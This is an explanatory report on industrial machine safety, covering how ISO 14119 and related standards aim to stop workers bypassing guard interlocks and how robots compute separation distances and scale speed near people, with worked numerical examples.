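Designers can code the actuator so that the switch accepts only a matching one. Under ISO 14119, coding is low-level if there are up to nine variations and high-level if there are more than 1,000. If a plant has 90 doors and nine codes, spread evenly, each spare actuator works on ten doors. With more than 1,000 codes, it would probably work on only one.

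Coding doesn't help if the worker unscrews the actuator from the door and leaves it in the switch, because the switch still detects the correct actuator. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, therefore recommends fastening the actuator permanently, for example with rivets, glue or single-use screws. Switch makers supply such screws, but DGUV says machine builders usually don't use them. The designer can also mount the switch out of reach or behind a cover.

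Monitoring detects a bypass after somebody has made it. The control system compares the signals from the door switch with what the machine is doing. For example, workers may have to enter the cell every shift to replace worn welding tips. If the controls register new tips but no open door, somebody has probably bypassed the switch. SHP, a British safety magazine, also mentions cyclic testing, in which the controls regularly check that the interlock still responds. These checks are more likely to catch a permanent bypass than a brief one.

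### What changed in the 2024 edition

ISO 14119 covers bypassing in clause 7 of the 2013 edition, "Design to minimize defeat possibilities of interlocking devices", and in clause 8 of the 2024 edition, "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". The annex on assessing the motive moved from H to G in the 2024 edition.

The contents changed less than the new title suggests. Clause 8 has about two pages on system design and the procedure, followed by about five on making interlocks harder to bypass. The main changes listed in the foreword include nothing about motive. Fortress criticised the draft revision for still emphasising extra measures rather than why an operator would want to bypass an interlock.

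Some of the smaller changes make the rules on hardening stricter. An actuator now counts as coded only if the switch evaluates the code. New rules also cover retaining and copying keys for trapped-key systems. In these systems, a worker can take the key that opens the door only once the machine is safe, and the machine can't run until she returns it.

Europe adopted the new edition in 2025. An amendment followed in June 2026, which IBF Solutions describes as editorial.

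### The IFA matrix

The procedure depends on judging whether a motive is foreseeable. IFA, the DGUV research institute behind the 2020 to 2022 survey, developed an assessment matrix for this, which ISO 14119 has adopted. The matrix is available as a spreadsheet and as a free web application, which DGUV's *MaSeM* describes. The user should know how to operate the machine and can apply the matrix during design, before delivery or once the machine is in use.

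The method works roughly like this:

1. List the machine's operating modes and safeguards.
2. For each safeguard, list every task that people do in the area it protects.
3. For each task, ask whether the selected operating mode permits it and whether a worker can do it without bypassing the safeguard. If either answer is no, the machine is not safe and the design has to change.
4. If both answers are yes, grade each benefit that a worker would gain from a bypass, such as higher output or a better view.
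5. If there are no benefits, there is no incentive. If there are any, even minor ones, look for a more practical safeguard.

Here is one row for the welding cell, with invented answers and a selection of the benefits:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Interlocked door |
| Task | Pull a jammed part out of the fixture |
| Operating mode | Automatic |
| Does the mode permit the task? | Yes, once the open door has stopped the robot |
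| Can a worker do it without a bypass? | Yes |
| Higher output | Large benefit: no reset or restart, saving 45 seconds per jam |
| Fewer interruptions | Large benefit: the robot keeps working |
| Less walking | Small benefit: no trip to the reset button |
| Better view | Small benefit: no mesh in the way |
| Greater precision | No benefit |
| **Result** | **There is an incentive, so look for a more practical safeguard** |

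If the task is instead to find out why the parts jam, the technician has to watch the moving arm from close by, but automatic mode requires a closed door and the cell has no other mode. She can't do the job without a bypass, so the cell fails at the third step. IFA's *A new app* (2018) describes these yes-or-no questions as crucial, since a "no" makes the machine unsafe however small the benefits of bypassing are.

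Grading the benefits is less clear-cut. Tomei, a Canadian engineer, recommends scoring each benefit and also looking at the total, because several that seem harmless individually can combine into a real motive. How often the task occurs also matters, but DGUV does not list it as an input. Saving 45 seconds per jam adds up to 9 minutes a shift if there are 12 jams, but almost nothing if there is one a month. An assessor would have to remember to consider frequency when choosing between "small" and "large".

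The matrix also doesn't account for the company using the machine. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* reports that the IFA survey found a statistically significant correlation between managers tolerating bypassing and how often it happened. A designer can't know which managers will buy the machine. For this reason, *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* argues that the matrix can reveal a motive but not whether anyone will act on it. The researchers also found no indication that anyone had tested the matrix.

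A test would not be hard to design. Assessors could rate new machines before delivery, and inspectors could check a year later which safeguards people had bypassed. Without such a test, IFA's position that machines with a high incentive to bypass must not go into service seems rather strict if it rests only on graded benefits. The position is much easier to defend for a machine that fails the yes-or-no questions, because assessors can predict a bypass without a statistical study when a safeguard makes a necessary job impossible.

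### The Quebec tool

Haghighi and colleagues designed their spreadsheet of 72 incentives for machines already in use, taking ISO 14119 as their starting point. It turns the assessor's entries for each task and safeguard into one of four probability levels:

| Probability of bypassing | Do people already bypass the safeguard? | Incentives marked |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | At least half have a significant effect |
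| Significant | Yes | Fewer than half have a significant effect |
| Moderate | No | At least one |
| Low | No | None |

In the trial at the four Quebec companies, seven of the 20 bypassed safeguards were rated "High" and the other 13 "Significant". People bypassed one of the seven, an enclosure around a conveyor, to clear jams. The assessor marked that bypassing it saved time, avoided a program restart and let people remove products without interrupting production, but not that the task required removing the safeguard. Much as in the invented row for the welding cell, the worker can do the job with the safeguard on, but it takes longer.

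The researchers report 82% satisfaction with the tool, based on six yes-or-no questions answered by each of four companies. Of the 22 clear answers, 18 were yes. All four companies agreed that the probability levels were accurate, but this is weak evidence that the tool can predict anything. A safeguard gets one of the top two levels only if the assessor has already entered that people bypass it, so those levels mostly repeat what the assessor knew.

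Oddly, the rule for "High" also means that finding another incentive to bypass a safeguard can lower the estimated probability of bypass. Suppose an assessor marks eight incentives, four of them significant, which gives "High". If she then notices a ninth, slight incentive, only four of the nine are significant and the level drops to "Significant".

On a new machine, where nobody has bypassed anything yet, even a very poor safeguard can't score above "Moderate", so the tool is of little use for ranking designs. Haghighi and colleagues suggest combining it with the IFA matrix so that designers learn about problems found in the factory.

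### Removing the motive or hardening the interlock

Fortress argues that making interlocks harder to bypass only moves the problem elsewhere. The Quebec results give this some support. Workers had to remove most of the bypassed safeguards to do the task, and a better-coded switch would not have changed that. Six of the 20 were fixed guards at the paper company, and these had no switch to harden. DGUV notes that designers must use an interlocked movable guard instead of a fixed one where people need access more than once a week.

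Removing the motive can also help production. DGUV's checklist for manufacturers includes whether work can resume immediately after someone enters the machine, and whether the workpiece is still usable. If opening the door ruins a half-finished weld, the worker has a reason to bypass the switch even if the restart is quick. A door that stays locked until the weld is complete would remove that reason.

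But designers can't foresee every motive. The plant may speed up the line years later, or a new supervisor may tell people to keep the robot running. Habit can also outlast whatever first caused the bypassing. The Quebec practitioners marked habit for 11 of the 20 bypassed safeguards, and they also marked 11 of the 20 as easy to disable. DGUV warns that people may bypass a safeguard even for a small benefit if doing so takes little time or material, so it wants designers to make bypassing take more effort from the start. This goes further than the ISO procedure, in which a designer who foresees no motive can stop after the basic measures.

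The earlier example of a robot with 58 needless stops a shift shows how the two approaches combine:

| Design | Time to make the bypass | Time lost per stop | Bypass pays for itself after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 minutes | 45 seconds | 16 stops, within the first shift |
| Harder to bypass | 2 hours | 45 seconds | 160 stops, in the third shift |
| Quicker restart | 12 minutes | 5 seconds | 144 stops, in the third shift |
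| Both | 2 hours | 5 seconds | 1,440 stops, after about 25 shifts |

Workers don't calculate like this, and a two-hour job may be beyond most of them. But a worker makes a permanent bypass once and benefits from it every shift, so hardening alone may only delay it. Hardening should work better against short bypasses, since nobody would spend two hours on one to save six minutes on a single fault.

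The order in ISO 14119 therefore seems right, but DGUV has a good point about cheap measures. If single-use screws come with the switch, there is little reason to leave them out just because nobody has thought of a motive for bypass yet. DGUV advises against permanent fastenings if the plant will need to replace a failed interlock quickly. If replacing the switch kept the line down for an hour, workers would have a new motive to bypass it.

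### Duties under other standards and EU law

ISO 14119 covers only interlocks on guards, but many robot cells also rely on light curtains and scanners. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risks, covers all three. Its 2010 edition requires designers to consider the incentive to bypass when they estimate risk, for example if a protective measure slows production or is difficult to use. DIN's draft of the next edition defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as unintended use that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A worker who bypasses a door that takes up 9 minutes of her shift seems to fit that definition.

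According to Fortress, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety functions, added requirements on minimising the motive to bypass them. A safety function can start at any sensor, so a designer who replaces the fence with a scanner still has to consider the motive to bypass it.

These standards are voluntary, but the current EU law, the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC), is binding. DGUV's checklist cites the same section of the directive for two requirements. Safeguards must not block the view of the work more than necessary, which reduces the motive to bypass them, and people must not be able to bypass them by simple means. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) keeps both requirements and replaces the directive on 20 January 2027.

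If a plant runs a machine with a bypassed safeguard, DGUV holds the plant responsible first. The manufacturer can also be liable if the bypass was foreseeable and the design did not adequately account for it. In Germany, the manufacturer must monitor how customers use its machines after the sale, including whether they bypass safeguards.

A CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a machine meets EU law. Half of the bypassed machines in the 2006 German study had one, so a machine can have the mark and still give workers a motive to bypass its safeguards.

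## How does a robot work out how far away a person must be?

A worker has less reason to bypass a safeguard that stops the robot only when she is close enough to be hurt. In one such safeguard, called speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away she is and the safety layer slows or stops the arm accordingly. This protects her only if the arm stops before she can touch it. The smallest distance between them that gives the arm enough time to stop is called the separation distance. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for people and robots in a shared space, gives a formula for it.

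*Safe physical HRI* (2019) defines the distance as that between any dangerous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared space. The arm's elbow therefore counts as much as its gripper.

### Building up the formula

Suppose the arm is moving straight towards a worker at speed v while she walks straight towards it at speed w. The sensor detects her, but the controls need a reaction time T before the arm begins to brake. It then slows down at a steady rate a. Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out the six parts of the distance:

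1. The worker keeps walking until the arm is at rest. Braking takes v/a seconds, so she covers w × (T + v/a).
2. The arm keeps moving at speed v during the reaction time and covers v × T.
3. While it brakes, the arm moves at v/2 on average for v/a seconds, so it covers v²/2a.
4. Part of her body can get past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, for example a hand between two beams. This is the intrusion allowance.
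5. The sensor's measurement of her position may be wrong by some amount.
6. The robot's position may also differ from the one its controls have calculated.

If C stands for the last three together, the formula is:

S = w(T + v/a) + vT + v²/2a + C

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) uses this compact version. Banner Engineering's *Safety Distance Calculation Safety Solution Guide* (2025) gives the older formula for light curtains, S = K × T + C. The person's travel is K × T, their speed multiplied by the total time until the machine stops, and C is the intrusion allowance. The formula has no term for the robot's travel because the danger zone behind the curtain is fixed.

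Take a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and 0.3 m for the allowance and errors. The distances in metres are:

| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s | Arm at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| She walks while the controls react | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| She walks while the arm brakes | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 |
| The arm moves while the controls react | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
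| The arm moves while it brakes | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Intrusion allowance and position errors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Separation distance** | **1.40** | **0.66** | **0.46** |

At 1 m/s, more than half of the distance comes from the worker's walking. Stronger brakes help mainly by giving her less time to walk. If the arm could brake twice as hard, the distance would fall from 1.40 m to 0.98 m, and 0.32 m of that 0.42 m reduction would come from her walking less.

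Even an arm at rest needs some distance from a person, because the controls act on a measurement that is up to 0.1 seconds old and may be off by 0.3 m. A worker measured at 0.46 m away could already be touching the arm, so the arm must not be moving.

### The highest speed at each distance

The safety layer usually needs the answer the other way round, because it measures the distance and has to limit the speed. The formula is a quadratic equation in v, and solving it gives:

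v = √(w² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − w

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the same expression as its speed limit. With the numbers from the example, it simplifies to v = √(1.1225 + 5S) − 1.85:

| Measured distance | Highest speed towards the person |
|---|---|
| 0.46 m or less | 0 |
| 0.6 m | 0.18 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.41 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.62 m/s |
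| 1.4 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.49 m/s |
| 3.0 m | 2.17 m/s |

Each extra metre of distance allows a smaller increase in speed than the one before, because a faster arm takes longer to stop and travels further while stopping. The curve of permitted speed against distance therefore bends downwards, and a straight line between two points on it never exceeds the limit. For example, a designer could let the speed rise evenly from zero at 0.46 m to 1 m/s at 1.40 m. Bajrami and colleagues modelled their two factory cells with a straight ramp like this, partly because a safety assessor can easily understand it during acceptance testing.

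A robot arm less than 0.46 m from a person doesn't have to stop if its designer also uses power and force limiting. This method allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that the contact stays below pain or injury limits.

The limit applies only to speed towards the person. Pupa and colleagues argue that slowing an arm that is moving away from them is needlessly cautious. Their controller calculates how fast each link of the arm is approaching the person, then slows the whole arm by the same factor until every link is within its limit. The arm still follows its planned path, but more slowly.

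The compact formula can give too short a distance when the arm moves sideways. An arm that sweeps past the worker at 1 m/s has no speed towards her, so the formula gives it the same 0.46 m as an arm at rest. But the arm still takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, and she could walk 0.8 m into its path in that time. Adding the 0.3 m for the allowance and errors brings the required distance to 1.10 m. Calculating her travel from the arm's real stopping time, rather than from its speed towards her, corrects the error.

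### When an assumption is wrong

Each number in the formula is an assumption about the person, the robot or the sensor. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time. The last column assumes that the safety layer begins stopping the arm when the worker's body is exactly 1.40 m away, and that nothing else uses up the 0.3 m set aside for the allowance and errors.

| What is different | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Speed of the arm when she reaches it |
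|---|---|---|
| She runs at 3 m/s | 2.10 m | 0.32 m/s |
| The arm brakes at only 1.5 m/s² | 1.96 m | 0.23 m/s |
| The reaction takes 0.3 seconds | 1.92 m | 0.31 m/s |
| Her hand is 0.7 m closer than the nearest point the sensor detects | 2.10 m | 0.54 m/s |

In every row the arm has slowed considerably before contact and would travel only another 2 to 6 centimetres. If the arm is light and there is free space behind her, she might only get a bruise, but a heavy arm could crush her hand against the fixture in that distance.

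The 1.6 m/s in the example is a walking speed. ISO 13855, the standard on placing safeguards, describes its approach speeds as proven in practice, but it excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. In the example, the arm would still stop in time for someone moving at up to 2.2 m/s if nothing else used up the 0.3 m. That covers a slow jog but not a sprint, and perhaps not a worker who trips and falls towards the arm. Hands can also move faster than feet. Banner Engineering gives a range of 1.6 to 2.5 m/s, depending on the application, and at 2.5 m/s the separation distance rises from 1.40 m to 1.85 m.

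More often the assumed speed is too high, because most people near a robot are standing at a bench or walking past. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes that the 1.6 m/s applies only if the system doesn't monitor the person's speed. For a worker who stands still throughout, the distance would be 0.60 m. But she could start walking at any moment, so the system can safely use a lower speed only if it forecasts what she will do in the next half second.

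A heavier part or a new gripper makes the arm harder to stop. If the plant switches to heavier parts and nobody measures the stopping time again, the safety layer still lets the arm move at 1 m/s with a person 1.40 m away, when the distance should now be 1.96 m. Brake wear also lengthens the stopping time. Banner Engineering recommends adding at least 20% to a machine's stop time if it comes from a specification rather than a measurement. In the example, adding 20% increases the required distance from 1.40 m to 1.57 m.

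The **reaction time** covers the whole chain from the sensor through the controls to the brakes. When the robot moves at 1 m/s, every extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 m to the required distance. If a camera system needs time to find people in an image, that delay can easily add more distance than the camera's better view saves.

Very short distances in the literature are worth checking for the same reason. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives an example with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and an arm moving at up to 5 m/s. It calculates a distance of 0.236 m, before adding the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position. This is too low because the sum leaves out the 0.05 m error listed for the robot's own position and uses a stopping distance of only 0.05 m. The arm is supposed to stop from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds, and at a steady rate of braking it would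 travel 0.25 m in that time. Correcting both gives about 0.49 m, and the arm would still have to brake at five times the acceleration of gravity.

Cameras and laser scanners need a clear line of sight. If the worker leans over the fixture with one arm behind a metal part, the sensor may measure the distance to her shoulder rather than her hand. This is the worst case in the table. Faster brakes are a poor remedy, and a second sensor on the other side of the fixture is better.

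Pupa and colleagues assume that the arm keeps a constant speed during the reaction time, until it starts to brake. A misbehaving planner could command it to speed up. If the arm accelerated at 2.5 m/s² for the 0.1 seconds of reaction time, it would reach 1.25 m/s and need a distance of 1.69 m rather than 1.40 m. Designers can avoid relying on the planner by using the highest speed that the safety layer permits, rather than the arm's current speed, to calculate the distance. This reduces output, because the robot then has to keep a larger distance even when it is moving slowly.

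### Fixed zones and distances to the moving arm

The simplest way to apply the formula is to draw zones on the floor. Pupa and colleagues describe the usual layout, in which the robot runs at full speed while people are in the outer zone, slows when someone enters the middle zone and stops when someone enters the inner one. With the numbers from the example, the robot could move at 1 m/s while everyone is more than 1.40 m away and at 0.25 m/s when someone is between 1.40 m and 0.66 m away, and it would stop when someone comes closer than 0.66 m.

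A fixed zone doesn't move with the arm, so the designer has to measure it from the edge of the space the arm can reach. As with a light curtain, the designer doesn't add the robot's travel. If the arm reaches 1.5 m from its base and moves at 1 m/s, the zone has to extend 1.10 m further, to 2.60 m from the base. Suppose a worker stands 2.0 m from the base while the arm is working on the far side. She is 0.5 m from the edge of the arm's reach, so with a fixed zone the robot has to stop or slow to 0.06 m/s. If the nearest moving part of the arm is 2.0 m away from her, a system that measures this distance could let it approach her at up to 1.49 m/s.

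Sensing at floor level makes the difference larger, because a worker's hands can be well ahead of the legs that a floor scanner detects. Banner Engineering gives an intrusion allowance of 1.2 m for safety mats, which also detect people by their feet. Using 1.2 m instead of 0.3 m would extend the fixed zone to 3.50 m from the base. If people could approach from all sides, the zone would cover about 38 square metres instead of 21, so many more passers-by would enter it.

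Fixed zones still have practical advantages. The sensor only has to detect whether somebody is in the zone, and an engineer can test that by walking up to the boundary with a stopwatch and a test piece. Bajrami and colleagues point out that every zone configuration has to pass acceptance testing, so the plant sets it once and can't adjust it from minute to minute.

Measuring a person's distance from the moving arm takes more equipment. The sensors usually stand outside the robot, which is how Marvel and Norcross describe the method in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. Kumar, Arora and Sahin (2019), in *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays*, instead strapped three rings of eight small laser sensors around the arm. Each sensor measures distance from the time its light takes to return. Because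 the rings move with the arm, they measure the distance between it and a person directly, and a fixture in the middle of the cell is less likely to hide the person from all of the sensors.

This prototype also shows how sensors can limit the system. The sensors worked best up to 1.31 m, and with the braking and reaction time of the example, that range would restrict the arm to 0.92 m/s no matter how far away people were. Each sensor covers 25 degrees, so eight of them cover at most 200 of the 360 degrees around the arm. If they are evenly spaced, the gaps are about 0.35 m wide at a distance of 1 m, which is wide enough for a hand to fit through.

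The sensors on the arm also detect the arm itself. Kumar and colleagues used a simulation to predict which readings would come from the robot or its fixed surroundings, and ignored those. But a hand resting on a fixture is at nearly the same distance from the sensors as the fixture, so the filter could also remove the hand's readings.

Some research systems continuously measure a person's whole body and keep the robot moving while she is only about 0.2 m away, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). They calculate everywhere the person and the robot could get to before the robot stops, rather than using the simple formula. To reach 0.2 m with the formula, a very slow arm would need a reaction time of 0.05 seconds and a total allowance of 0.12 m. Better sensing would therefore have to roughly halve the example's 0.1 seconds and 0.3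 m.

### Changes in the standards

The formula became binding in 2025, when ISO 10218-2 took it over from ISO/TS 15066. It is now in Annex L, which is normative, so a cell must meet it to comply with the standard. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions and finds that the new one also ties speed and separation monitoring more closely to performance levels, which measure how rarely a safety function fails dangerously. Another binding annex sets minimum performance levels for particular safety functions.

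The instruction handbook now has to state the stopping distances, the number of people the system was designed for, and the response times and settings of the safety functions. This should help with the payload problem, because a plant that changes its gripper can measure the new stopping distance and compare it with the handbook's.

Hartmann and colleagues also describe new rules for protecting the settings of safety functions against unauthorised changes. These rules matter for bypassing because someone could enter a walking speed of 1.2 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s, which cuts the distance at 1 m/s from 1.40 m to 1.20 m. The robot then slows down less often, and the scanner still appears to work normally. The standard requires a checksum, a number that the controls calculate from the settings. Changing a setting changes the checksum, but someone has to compare it with the recorded one to detect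 the change.

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 added its own version of the method, called "speed and separation control", which covers steering the machine away from a person as well as slowing it down. It also added a separation distance that changes as the machine moves, and renamed the intrusion distance "reaching distance". According to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview published by a sensor maker, designers now have to add distance for measurement tolerances, which the robot formula already included. A light curtain or scanner placed under the 2010 edition may therefore be too close under the new rules. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from another maker of safety equipment, describes the calculation as more complex than before and some of the requirements as stricter.

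For robots, the distance in ISO 10218-2 still takes precedence, and none of these changes shortens it. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German firms that install robots, in which 75% said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Respondents named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

### What safety-rated sensors can measure

ISO 13855 covers light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats, laser scanners that monitor a flat or three-dimensional zone, and stereo cameras, which calculate depth from two views. Three-dimensional sensing is therefore no longer confined to research. It can reduce the intrusion allowance because it can detect an outstretched arm as well as legs.

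The standard defines detection capability as the ability to detect a specified test piece within a specified zone, which is a weaker guarantee than an accurate distance to the nearest fingertip. A designer can combine several zones to get the distance in steps, as in the layout with boundaries at 1.40 m and 0.66 m. For a continuous speed limit, the sensor must send its measurements to the robot, and the standard's definition of these devices allows a safety-related data connection as well as a simple on-off signal. The measured distance, its error and its delay then become part of the safety function, which must meet the required performance level from end to end.

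Machine-learning software can locate individual body parts. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses several such methods to find people in the workspace and sets the robot to the highest speed allowed at their distance. Even if the average error is only a few centimetres, the designer still needs two other figures for the formula: an upper limit on the error that holds even when someone wears unusual clothing or is half hidden, and the rate at which the software misses people entirely.

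Bajrami and colleagues used a camera that didn't have to meet these requirements. It recorded where people stood over several shifts, and software then proposed a smaller protective zone that still satisfied the formula. In one cell, the zone's radius shrank from 1.74 m to 1.44 m. A safety engineer reviewed the proposal, and the scanner already in the cell remained the only device that could stop the robot for a person. A camera error could lead to a badly chosen zone and more stops, but it couldn't make the scanner miss anybody.

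## How much output does gradual slowing save over a hard stop?

The distance formula sets the highest speed at which the arm may approach a worker from each distance. Designers can set lower speeds, and the simplest systems stop the robot as soon as anyone comes near. Graded speed scaling slows the robot in steps or continuously as a person approaches, and stops it only when the person gets too close. How much output this saves over a hard stop depends mainly on how close people come and how much of the shift they spend at that distance.

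### Four scaling laws

A scaling law is the rule that sets the robot's speed at each distance. The robot in the earlier example normally moves at 1 m/s and needs 1.40 m to stop before a walking person reaches it. A designer could give it any of these laws:

- **Stop only:** the robot runs at full speed while everyone is more than 1.40 m away, and otherwise stops.
- **Three zones:** it runs at full speed beyond 1.40 m and at 0.25 m/s between 1.40 m and 0.66 m, and stops when someone is closer.
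- **Linear ramp:** its speed falls evenly from 1 m/s at 1.40 m to zero at 0.46 m.
- **Continuous scaling:** it always uses the highest speed that the formula permits, for example 0.82 m/s at 1.2 m and 0.41 m/s at 0.8 m.

More steps bring a zone layout closer to the continuous law. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) used five steps in *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their robot stopped when a person was within 0.6 m, ran at 25%, 50% and 75% of its normal speed as the distance grew, and reached full speed at 1.6 m. They also point out that real cells often have fixed zones, or sensors that only detect whether somebody is there, instead of the continuous law many researchers assume.

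### One ten-second visit

Suppose a worker crosses the 1.40 m line, walks closer at 1.2 m/s, does a small job and walks back out across the line ten seconds after she came in. The controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm brakes and accelerates at 2.5 m/s². If the arm has fully stopped, the controls take one second to confirm that she has left and then restart it automatically. The speed limit applies whichever way the arm is moving.

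The time lost is the full-speed work that the robot misses:

time lost = ∫ (1 − v/v₀) dt

Here v is the robot's speed and v₀ is its normal speed. For example, a robot that runs at a quarter of its normal speed for eight seconds loses six seconds' worth of normal output.

Under the stop-only law, braking costs 0.2 seconds, standing still costs 9.5, the wait costs 1 and accelerating costs 0.2, for a total of 10.9 seconds. The other laws depend on how far from the arm she works:

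| Scaling law | She works 1.2 m away | 0.8 m away | 0.5 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only | 10.9 s | 10.9 s | 10.9 s |
| Three zones | 7.5 s | 7.5 s | 10.2 s |
| Linear ramp | 2.1 s | 6.1 s | 8.9 s |
| Continuous scaling | 1.8 s | 5.6 s | 8.7 s |

Gradual slowing helps most when the person stays near the edge. The three zones do badly at 1.2 m because they limit the robot to a speed slow enough to be safe at 0.66 m. At 0.5 m, every law nearly stops the robot. The linear ramp is never more than about half a second worse than continuous scaling, so a designer loses little by choosing the ramp, which is easier to check.

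These figures assume an automatic restart. If somebody has to press a reset button after every stop, the stop-only robot could easily lose 45 seconds, as in the earlier example of nuisance trips. A robot that has only slowed down needs no reset.

Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla (2025), in *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics*, measured a similar visit in a New York laboratory. Their robot needed 60 seconds for six work cycles when nobody was near. In the test, a person spent ten seconds in an outer zone, ten in the inner zone and ten more in the outer zone. When the robot stopped for anyone in view, it reached 61.8% of its normal efficiency, or about 97 seconds for the job. When it ran at half speed while the person was in the outer zone, it reached 66.7%, or about 90 seconds.

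Twenty seconds at half speed should have saved about ten seconds, but it saved only seven. Interrupting movements and starting new ones presumably took up some of the difference. With smoother speed changes, the job took about 93 seconds. The researchers consider the smoothing worthwhile because sudden changes are risky with heavy loads. They also report a 98% collision avoidance rate for all three versions, which is far too low for a safeguard.

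### Letting a slow robot touch people

Slowing alone saves little output when the job keeps a worker right beside the arm. Designers can avoid this loss by combining speed and separation monitoring with power and force limiting, so that the robot slows to a speed at which contact with a person is permitted and keeps working.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, give the specification's formula for that speed:

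v = F / √(μk)

F is the highest permitted force on the body part, k is the body part's stiffness, and μ is the reduced mass of the body part and the robot, given by 1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot). The formula treats the body part as a spring that absorbs all the energy of the impact, ½μv². A spring compressed with force F stores energy F²/(2k), and setting the two energies equal gives the speed v.

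The specification calculates the robot's mass as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 24 kg of moving parts and no load counts as 12 kg. Under the force limits that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list, this arm could touch a hand at up to 0.68 m/s but a chest at only 0.29 m/s. The force limit is 140 N for both, but the hand is so light that it moves away with the blow.

The saving also depends on which limit the designer uses. *Safe physical HRI* calculates 0.50 m/s for the chest with almost the same robot because it uses a higher limit for brief impacts, equal to 240 N on one square centimetre. The researchers then chose 0.42 m/s to be cautious. If the robot in the ten-second visit could keep moving at 0.42 m/s, continuous scaling would lose 5.5 seconds instead of 8.7 when the worker is 0.5 m away. With the worker 1.2 m away, this would make no difference because the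 robot is already moving faster than 0.42 m/s.

The same researchers tried five arrangements on a mock task, in which an arm moved objects while a person repeatedly came in to replace one. Two arrangements measured the person's distance from the robot's base, like a fixed zone, and three measured it from the moving arm. The quickest slowed the robot to 0.42 m/s when any part of the person's upper body came within 1.33 m, and stopped it only if the head came within 0.60 m. They made an exception for the head because they read the specification as forbidding a moving robot to touch it. The second quickest used the same distances but stopped the robot for any of the tracked body parts. (All of these distances are before an allowance for the size of the body parts.)

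Gradual slowing had to begin farther from a person than a hard stop. A direct stop from full speed needed 1.17 m, but the graded robot needed 1.33 m to slow down and still have 0.60 m left to stop. A passer-by at 1.25 m would therefore slow the graded robot but leave the stop-only robot at full speed.

The soldering robot in South Korea also combined the two methods, slowing to 70% of its normal speed when someone entered its outer zone. Kim and colleagues calculated that the arm would carry at most 0.295 J at the reduced speed. This is below the limits they used for the hand (0.49 J) and chest (1.60 J), but well above the face limit (0.11 J). They consider contact with the face unlikely because the arms work below head height, and note that slowing to about 43% of normal speed would meet the face limit too.

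However, their calculation covers only blunt contact with a body part that is free to move away. One of the two arms carries a soldering iron, which can burn someone at any speed. Power and force limiting is therefore much easier to justify for a smooth gripper than for a hot or sharp tool.

### Choosing a field size in two production cells

Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA, a German manufacturing research institute, tested their camera-based method in two robot cells in normal production. In both, the robot slows along a linear ramp when a person enters the warning field and stops when the person enters the protective field inside it.

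Since a large field catches more passers-by and a small one forces the robot to slow down or brake harder, the researchers gave each possible field a cost:

cost = c₁ × stop rate + c₂ × (1 − v/v₀)

The first term is the time lost to stops, where c₁ is the time lost per stop, including the restart and acceleration. The second is the loss from running at v, the highest speed the field allows, instead of the normal speed v₀. Software estimated the stop rate by counting how often each field would have stopped the robot, using paths that a camera had recorded over several shifts. It tested every field on the same traffic, so a busy shift could not skew the comparison.

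In this invented example, a busy walkway runs between 1.2 m and 1.4 m from the robot. Each stop costs 45 seconds, and the speeds come from the distance formula:

| Protective field | Highest speed | Stops per hour | Lost to stops | Lost to lower speed | Total lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.41 m/s | 1 | 0.8 min | 35.2 min | 36.0 min |
| 1.0 m | 0.62 m/s | 2 | 1.5 min | 22.5 min | 24.0 min |
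| 1.2 m | 0.82 m/s | 5 | 3.8 min | 10.9 min | 14.6 min |
| 1.4 m | 1.00 m/s | 30 | 22.5 min | 0 min | 22.5 min |

The 1.2 m field is best because it ends just before the walkway. But if a stop took only 10 seconds, the 1.4 m field would lose 5 minutes an hour and the 1.2 m field nearly 12. A plant with slow restarts may therefore do best with a slower robot as well.

In one of the real cells, people spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered much of the rest, so the software proposed shortening the field from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, or about 17%. With the braking and reaction time of the earlier example, this would lower the highest permitted speed from 1.29 m/s to 1.03 m/s. A robot that normally moves at 1 m/s would lose nothing, because its old field was larger than it needed. A faster robot would lose some speed and need fewer stops to make up for it.

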